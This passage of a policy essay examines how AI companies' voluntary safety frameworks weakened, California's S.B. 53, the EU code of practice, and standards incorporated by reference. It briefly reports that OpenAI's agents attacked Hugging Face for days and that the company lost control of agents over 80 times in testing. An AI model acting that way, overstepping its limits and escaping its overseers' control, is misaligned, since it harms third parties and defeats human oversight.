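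Some of these changes look like ordinary maintenance. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses, including a round of tests that ran three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and few outsiders would have noticed if it had said nothing. It responded to the late tests partly by relaxing the rule, doubling the interval between tests. The exclusion of insiders from the level 3 security standard in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic gave a technical reason, but it made the change in the same month that it first put level 3 safeguards into effect.

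OpenAI's clause of April 2025 lets it lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could lower its requirements to just above those of its least careful competitor.

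Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 went further. Under the old policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did, and to pause if it couldn't. Firstpost reports that the company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for dropping the pause. In its announcement, Anthropic put more weight on how hard the risk was to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies, including a laboratory trial, had not shown that it was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. Anthropic also wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were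 easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

A company that never breaks a promise may indeed have promised very little, but the timing of Anthropic's policy change is bad for anyone who wants to rely on voluntary commitments. Anthropic kept its promise at level 3, where by its own account the safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost, and changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the promise might have become very expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them, but a pause that a company can cancel before it begins gives the public little assurance.

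Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two narrower promises to delay. They apply only to models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress plausibly due to automated research. If Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people about competition. In such a race, Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. If comparisons with competitors played a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit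 Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

Later in 2026 Anthropic also did more than its policy required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a law requiring risk assessments, audits, limits on self-improving AI, a slower pace of development and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators have already begun work at Anthropic. The pause covers only releases because Amodei still opposes a halt to AI development, and the company can end it at any time.

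### Alleged breaches and what California has done

Within six weeks of S.B. 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it said OpenAI had released the model without them.

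OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal safety group had found no such autonomy in the model. The company conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and uses substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

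OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the document that announced the release, which is harder to police than the openly raised threshold in the earlier example. OpenAI had to publish and justify the new reading if it changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may protect a company that describes its compliance wrongly, but it doesn't excuse a failure to comply. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, and vague wording gives a company more room to argue.

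The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It acted publicly on a different matter, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had fallen below S.B. 53's incident-reporting threshold. In August several states warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

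California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it has improved safety since the summer.

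The heading of the complaint lists California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than S.B. 53. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices. It also lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice, so S.B. 53 could still matter in the case. A public nuisance claim depends on whether the company's conduct endangered the public, regardless of what the company promised. That standard is closer to the safety test that New York's legislature passed and then gave up.

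When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General also negotiated concessions from the company on the use of charitable assets and on prioritizing safety, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### One document for the state and another for the public

OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, about three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic already had such a document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February.

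Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance documents for S.B. 53 differ in the risks they cover as well as in ambition. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the law's lower threshold to the compliance documents. Those documents therefore have to address smaller disasters that the voluntary policy may omit. The promises to delay are in the voluntary policy.

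If the state can enforce only the compliance document, a company can drop an ambitious promise from its voluntary policy without having to explain itself under S.B. 53, and the rules that matter most in an emergency may have no legal force. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, but it works best against false descriptions of present practice. It can be enforced against a company that falsely says "we monitor every test", but mostly not against one that says "we aim to monitor every test", so companies have a reason to replace commitments with goals. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap consists of goals that the company says are not "hard commitments".

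Goals that a company sets for itself can still lead to safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

It is unclear whether a company may choose which of its documents counts as its legal framework. S.B. 53 defines a framework by what it contains, and a voluntary policy with protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk seems to fit the definition whatever its title. The Attorney General could argue that the duty to comply covers both documents. The company would answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has one. If the state won, it could enforce more promises, but companies might then publish fewer of them. That would be a loss, because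 employees, journalists and legislators can hold a company to an ambitious policy even when it is not legally enforceable.

### Why did the promises weaken?

Companies might promise less because a broken promise can now cost them money, because their competitors promise less, or because they have learned more about the risks.

Fear of liability can't fully explain the revisions, because several came before S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act became law. Companies could have been preparing for laws they expected, including the EU's. But by the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had a separate document for its legal duties, which should have reduced the legal risk of keeping the promise. Anthropic also took on new commitments in late 2026, when S.B. 53 was in force and California was suing its main competitor. Liability better explains the form that promises now take, with separate compliance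 documents and perhaps a preference for goals. The companies' official explanations don't mention fear of lawsuits, but this proves little because a company would be unlikely to give that reason.

Competition is the better-supported explanation. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's promises to delay both depend explicitly on what competitors do, and the SaferAI researchers found several companies that measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic itself cited competition. That reason is convenient because it puts part of the blame on others, but it can be tested. If competition is the cause, a law that holds every developer to the same minimum should let companies promise more, because none would fall behind its competitors by complying. S.B. 53 sets no such minimum for safeguards, so it does little to relieve competitive pressure.

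Better knowledge explains some of the smaller changes. Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to copy itself did not make it dangerous enough to need level 3 safeguards, which is a normal reason to relax a rule. The reasons for the 2026 rewrite were different. The company had learned that its tests couldn't settle how dangerous its models were, which calls for caution at least as much as for flexibility. Scientific uncertainty also can't explain the weak promises about governance, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require new science. The SaferAI researchers found the widest gap in governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company combining the best practice on each criterion would score 75%.

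Comparing large and small developers could better separate these explanations. S.B. 53's duty to comply with a framework applies only to large developers, while competition and new evidence affect smaller ones too. If liability makes companies promise less, large developers' frameworks should weaken more after January 2026 than small developers' frameworks. The 2025 scores provide a baseline for measuring the change.

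## Laws that name a private technical standard

A legislature that doesn't want companies to choose their own safety limits, but doesn't know enough to set the limits itself, can adopt a standard that someone else wrote. American legislatures often do this. Many building and electrical codes are essentially short legal orders to follow a long standard that a private body wrote and sells. *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws “Incorporated By Reference” is Fair Use*, by the lawyers Gesmer and Updegrove (2023), contrasts this with most other countries, where government agencies or quasi-public bodies develop standards from the top down.

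For frontier AI, incorporation by reference could fix the main weakness of S.B. 53, because a developer can't raise a threshold set in someone else's document. But this only works if a good enough standard exists to reference.

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose a state requires developers to protect unreleased model weights under "Standard X, 2026 edition". This is a fixed reference, so the legal duty stays the same even if the body that publishes Standard X weakens it in 2027. If the law instead names "the current edition of Standard X", the reference is moving, and the weaker text becomes law on the day the body publishes it, without a vote or public consultation.

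Legislators who adopt a fixed edition of a standard can at least read it first, but those who also adopt its future editions hand decisions to people they did not appoint and voters can't remove. American courts are wary of such delegation, especially to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Some state courts have rejected references to future editions of private codes on similar grounds, though others are more tolerant. Federal agencies must name a fixed edition, because the Office of the Federal Register's approval does not cover later amendments.

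### The boiler code

Steam boilers are the classic American case. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. Typical operating pressure had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881.

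The law changed after a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's *Engineering History* recounts that the boiler shot through three floors and the roof, and that burning coals set fire to the wreckage. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at the Hartford company, who found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", and a five-man state board published detailed rules the next year.

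Ohio, Michigan and then other states followed with their own codes. A manufacturer had to meet the code of each state where customers would use its boilers, which was difficult and expensive, according to a presentation by the California Department of Industrial Relations. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of state inspectors, describes one boiler that carried 22 different stamps. ASME began work on a uniform code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the "1914 Edition", a book of 114 small pages.

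Massachusetts passed the first binding boiler law before the private code existed, and manufacturers' interest in a common standard grew out of having to obey several different laws. As a comparison for AI, boilers therefore give little support to the idea that industry must work out good practice before a state can regulate.

California adopted the "Edition of 1914" by name, with changes that applied only to existing installations. Western manufacturers feared that Eastern firms would take over the market, but the department says California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost. This is one company's experience, and those years included the First World War, so the code may account for only part of the improvement.

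States also took some control of the private process. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* lists a committee formed in 1916 whose members all represented states or cities that had adopted the code or were about to. In 1919, Ohio's chief inspector and six colleagues founded the National Board to enforce the code uniformly. By ASME's count, 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code.

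The national figures can't show whether the code prevented explosions. Sources disagree on the count for 1880, with ASME giving 159 explosions and the Hartford company 170. The handbook *Steam*, by the boiler makers Babcock & Wilcox, reports 198 for 1887 but adds that many more went unrecorded. None of these counts allows for the growing number of boilers. Even if explosions fell after 1915, the code might not be the reason, because factories were switching to electric motors and insurers were inspecting boilers anyway. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* credits those inspections with preventing disasters, and lists 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale that inspectors found in 1915 alone. Figures from before and after the early 1990s are also hard to compare, because the National Board changed its reporting form then to get more accurate data, as it explains in *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure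 Vessel Incidents* (1997).

The engineering is better evidence than the totals. The Brockton boiler had a crack in a lap seam, a joint where one edge of the plate overlaps the other. Inspectors could not see such cracks. The 1914 code required a different kind of joint on shells more than 36 inches across, which removed the place where the cracks formed. This change almost certainly prevented some explosions, though nobody can say how many.

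States still handle editions differently. The National Board's synopsis of state rules lists Alabama as using the 2017 edition of the ASME code but the "Current Edition" of the board's own inspection code, so only the reference to the inspection code moves to each new edition automatically. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services has updated its references by amending its rules, and printed selected passages from the new editions in an appendix. Wisconsin's method seems the best of these because a public official has to look at each new edition before it binds anyone, but it requires an agency with the power to make rules and the staff to read the standards.

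### The federal preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private, voluntary consensus bodies rather than their own, unless this would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget.

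The 2016 revision of the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 defines a voluntary consensus body. Such a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests so that no group dominates, offer due process and appeals, and decide by consensus, meaning general agreement but not unanimity. Agencies that use these bodies' standards save the cost of writing their own and get a great deal of expert labour free. More than 800 volunteers, for example, work on ASME's boiler code.

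The policy covers how an agency regulates once it has decided to, and it doesn't bind states. The circular's conditions are still a useful test for any AI standard a state might want to name, because a private rule-maker whose members all share a commercial interest may write a rule that suits them.

### Interested firms and paid access

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) lost money after one company used the society's boiler code against a competitor. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A smaller rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer in 1971. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's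 chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a discouraging answer, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved their scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to police their members.

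A fixed reference to the code would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the power lay in interpreting the code, whose text never changed. OpenAI used the same power when it explained what its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Antitrust law is also of limited use when the largest firms supply most of the volunteers who work on a standard and it gradually comes to describe what those firms already do.

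A law that requires people to follow a standard sold for a fee fails in a different way, because they must pay to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, responded by posting hundreds of standards incorporated into law online, and three standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement. In September 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the non-profit, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023). The court held that posting incorporated standards without charge, for non-commercial purposes, is fair use. The standards bodies keep their copyrights, however, and the ruling doesn't require them to publish anything for free.

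The standards bodies reply that sales fund their work. Volunteers write the text, but staff and meetings cost money. If sales collapsed, the bodies might have to charge participants, which would favour the large firms that can afford to send people. This is a serious argument, because fixing one failure could worsen the other. The court wasn't persuaded that sales would collapse. It reasoned in part that the bodies update their standards faster than regulators update their references, so professionals would keep buying the newest edition while the free copies were often old. That reasoning fits references to a fixed edition. Under a moving reference, the newest edition would itself be the law, and a free copy would compete directly with the one the bodies sell.

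### What Texas, Colorado and California did

No American state has required frontier developers to follow a named technical standard. The closest provisions are in general AI laws from Texas and Colorado, which treat following a named standard mainly as evidence that a company behaved responsibly.

| Law | Text it names | Edition | Effect of following the text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
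| California's S.B. 53 (2025) | None | The developer chooses | A standard binds the developer if its framework promises to follow it | In force |
| Texas's H.B. 149 (2025) | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | "Most recent version" of the profile | Supports a defence for violations found in an internal review | In force |
| Colorado's S.B. 24-205 (2024) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | "Latest version" for NIST; no date for ISO | Helps show that a risk programme is reasonable; supports a defence | Replaced in May 2026 |

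The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, so its framework, though voluntary, is not a private standard. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from two international standards bodies, and readers have to buy it.

S.B. 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A developer could probably meet this duty by explaining that it has looked at the available standards and follows few of them. If it promises in the framework to follow one, that promise is enforceable, because the developer must comply with its framework. In effect, the company decides which standards to incorporate by reference, and it can later remove them by revising the framework.

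The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it "substantially complies" with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. The act offers the same defence, without reference to NIST, to a company that discovers a violation through feedback from others or adversarial testing. The NIST route will probably matter little, because the act's prohibitions for private companies mostly concern intentional conduct, such as building a system to incite suicide, which a company would rarely need an internal review to discover.

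The Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave standards a larger role. Its act covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies using those systems had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that found and cured a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an acceptable substitute. The Attorney General could designate further frameworks.

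The words "latest version" meant that NIST, a federal agency, could change one of the benchmarks in a Colorado law against discrimination without a vote in Colorado. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics, from its framework. Had NIST done so, the benchmark in Colorado's law would have changed too.

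Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on notices, record-keeping and human review of adverse decisions. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, the two places where the old act used the standards. The firm describes the change as removing vague standards and governance requirements.

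### Is any frontier standard precise enough?

The 1914 boiler code shows what a precise standard looks like. It gave a formula for the highest pressure at which a cylindrical boiler shell could operate:

maximum pressure = (tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (inside radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate, and the safety factor for new boilers was 5. For a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, a joint efficiency of 0.8, and half-inch steel plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, multiplying the steel's strength by the plate thickness and joint efficiency gives 22,000. Dividing that by 150, the radius times the safety factor, gives a maximum pressure of about 147 pounds per square inch. If an inspector finds the boiler running at 180, the owner is in violation even if he thinks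 the risk is acceptable.

Nothing comparable exists for catastrophic risk from AI. A developer can measure how many weapons-related tasks a model solves, but there is no accepted way to convert that score into a probability of disaster, and no agreed equivalent of the safety factor. The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and expressly leaves the acceptable level of risk to its users. The 2024 Generative AI Profile includes help with chemical and biological weapons among its twelve risks and suggests about 200 actions, but it doesn't specify which results should stop a release. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, can establish that a company has assigned responsibilities and runs internal audits. That would be useful, given how poorly companies scored on governance in the SaferAI researchers' assessment, but a company could meet the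 standard and still set its danger thresholds far too high.

NIST's newer work, a pilot project that began in 2025, is at an earlier stage. NIST writes first drafts of standards for private standards bodies to finish. By September 2025 it had circulated an outline of a draft standard on testing and evaluating AI, and the Frontier Model Forum commented on it.

The Frontier Model Forum has produced the most detailed technical guidance on frontier frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the industry-supported non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and advanced cyber risks. Eight of the 18 briefs, including three from the summer of 2026, have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging"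 in their titles. This caution is justified, because the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that developers use distinct assessment methods and that the evaluations vary considerably in the strength of their evidence. A law that required developers to follow the Forum's reports would probably let most of them continue their current practices.

The Forum would also struggle to pass the balance test in Circular A-119, because its members are the companies that the law would bind. Its stated mandate is to identify best practices and support standards development, and it doesn't claim to be a standards body, so a more balanced body could write the standard.

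Narrower subjects are more promising. S.B. 53 applies only above a computing threshold, so it matters how a company counts operations. The Forum published a brief on measuring training compute in May 2024, and a common counting method would be about as easy to check as the thickness of a boiler plate. Security controls for model weights are another candidate, since auditors already use detailed standards for general information security. Legislators could name standards for these subjects now and leave danger thresholds to a regulator or a court. Somebody would still need to update the references, which New York's new AI office could probably do by rule, as Wisconsin does for boilers.

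## Codes and standards that count as proof of compliance

Incorporation by reference makes a standard compulsory, even for a company that has found a better method. European product law usually leaves standards voluntary but presumes that a company following them complies with the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company that uses its own method has to prove that it works. The EU applies a weaker version of this presumption to frontier AI, and California's S.B. 53 contains a similar but narrower provision.

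### How the New Approach works

Before 1985 the European Community tried to put technical details into its directives. These usually needed the agreement of every member state, so negotiations over a single type of product could last for years. In May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted a resolution that became known as the New Approach. Directives would state only essential requirements, private standards bodies would write the details, and national authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the requirements. The first directive of this kind, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels such as compressed-air tanks.

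Today the European Commission asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a standard. Committees whose members come mostly from industry write it. The Commission then checks the text and lists it in the Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

Suppose a law bans toys that release harmful amounts of lead, and a listed standard describes a test for this. An authority that wants to ban a toy that passed the test must show that the toy still breaks the law. A manufacturer that uses a different test must explain in its technical documents why that test is good enough. The presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers, so passing the lead test doesn't show that a toy has no small parts that a child might swallow.

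Only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard falls short of the law, so a consumer group that finds a fault has to persuade one of them to object. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's listing. Withdrawal ends the presumption that those who follow the standard comply with the law, though the standards body may keep selling the text.

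### Two court rulings on harmonised standards

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on whether harmonised standards are private documents or part of the law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier because crushed stone containing pyrite damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The EU court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it. The Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and gives the result legal effect by listing it.

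The court also held that the presumption, which helps a product move freely around the EU market, doesn't bind a national court deciding whether goods sold under a contract were fit for use. A company that follows the standard can therefore still lose such a case.

The second case came from Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that won the US copyright case over posting standards online. Together with an Irish group, Right to Know, it asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, ruling that people have an overriding interest in reading the rules that apply to them. Unlike the American ruling, this one requires a public authority to release standards on request, though it doesn't abolish the copyright.

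After *James Elliott*, the Commission checked standards more strictly before listing them, and industry groups complained about the delays, which are a real drawback of treating private texts as law. A future harmonised standard for frontier AI would have the same benefits, since courts could interpret it and anyone could ask to read it, but it would probably also arrive late.

### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

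The AI Act imposes two sets of duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 53 requires nearly all of them to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

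CSIS notes that the act words these last four duties broadly and gives no specific compliance measures. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply them. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate that it meets Articles 53 and 55. Once a standard exists, following it would create a presumption of conformity.

Following the code carries less legal weight than a presumption of compliance, though neither is conclusive. Under a presumption, the Commission would have to show that the company fell short. By following the code, a company offers only evidence of compliance, which the Commission may find insufficient. The drafters acknowledged in the code's opening objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

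In practice the code still helps a company a good deal. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that enforcement against companies that adhere to the code will focus on whether they keep to it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. The act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

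### What the code took from the companies and what it added

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code and published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the duties in Article 55 and closely resembles the companies' own frameworks. Each signatory writes a framework, sets tiers of dangerous capability, plans safeguards for each tier and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

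CSIS attributes the resemblance to parallel processes involving the same companies, academics and advocacy groups. The chapter also goes considerably further than what most companies had promised.

| Subject | Company frameworks | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Companies set their own, often in vague words | Companies set their own, but these must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them |
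| Stopping rule | Varies; Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in 2026 | Develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Risks | Companies choose; OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus a search for others |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly optional | Required, with two exceptions |
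| Reports | Public, with redactions | Unredacted report to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Internal checks | Seven of twelve companies gave internal audit no role | Separate people to own, monitor and check the risk |

The text in the last row goes beyond current practice. The chapter presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Smaller companies get simpler versions of these rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

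Incident reporting is also stricter than in California. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, even if nobody was killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below California's threshold but seems to qualify as such a breach.

The chapter requires less public disclosure than S.B. 53. Signatories of the EU code need only publish a summary of their framework, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code works mainly by informing a regulator, so it depends more on that regulator being competent.

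A developer can lawfully raise its danger threshold in California in order to release a model, but it would have more to explain in the EU. Under the chapter, the company must show how the new threshold keeps the risk acceptable, and must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update. It could not justify the change by showing that competitors' models score just as high, since a common risk can still be unacceptable. The AI Office could reject the explanation, because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risk whatever its framework contains. But the chapter doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, so the outcome would depend on the AI Office's judgement.

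Under the chapter, a company can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. A reference model released after July 2025 must have passed a full risk assessment, and the company must have detailed knowledge of it. These conditions make the rule much stricter than OpenAI's clause on releases by rivals. Models already on the market in July 2025 need no such assessment, which is a weakness because being on the market doesn't show that they were safe.

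### What changed between drafts

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the latest work mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, but some changes between drafts were substantive.

The third draft of the code required companies to assess four kinds of systemic risk and left others, including many risks to fundamental rights, for them to consider. Civil society groups objected, and the final text partly met their demands. It keeps the four but also requires companies to search for further risks in five broad areas, including fundamental rights.

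Whistleblower protection became weaker between the third draft and the final chapter. The draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks, while the final chapter lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The EU's whistleblowing directive also applies, which limits the loss.

Outside evaluation caused the most heated argument. Companies objected, correctly, that the act itself doesn't require it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived, though CSIS says it was somewhat reduced. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception could apply often if few evaluators have the necessary skills and independence.

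The drafts don't show whose comments caused which change, and the chairs wrote only of "difficult trade-offs". But across the drafts, this voluntary text both gained and lost requirements under pressure, while the bills in California and New York mostly lost them before becoming law.

### Who signed and what the others must do

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that don't build frontier models. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list.

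xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and objected to other parts as harmful to innovation. Google signed everything but warned that the act could have unintended consequences. For xAI at least, the safety rules were the acceptable part.

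A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey the act. It must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright.

The code therefore affects companies that rejected it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code also informs how the Commission assesses other approaches. Meta may use different methods, but it will probably have to discuss them in the code's terms. That is reasonable for a company with a better method, but less comfortable for one that believes the code exceeds the law, because its approach is assessed against the text it disputes.

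### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year in between as time for companies to work with the AI Office. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while S.B. 53 allows fines of $1 million per violation.

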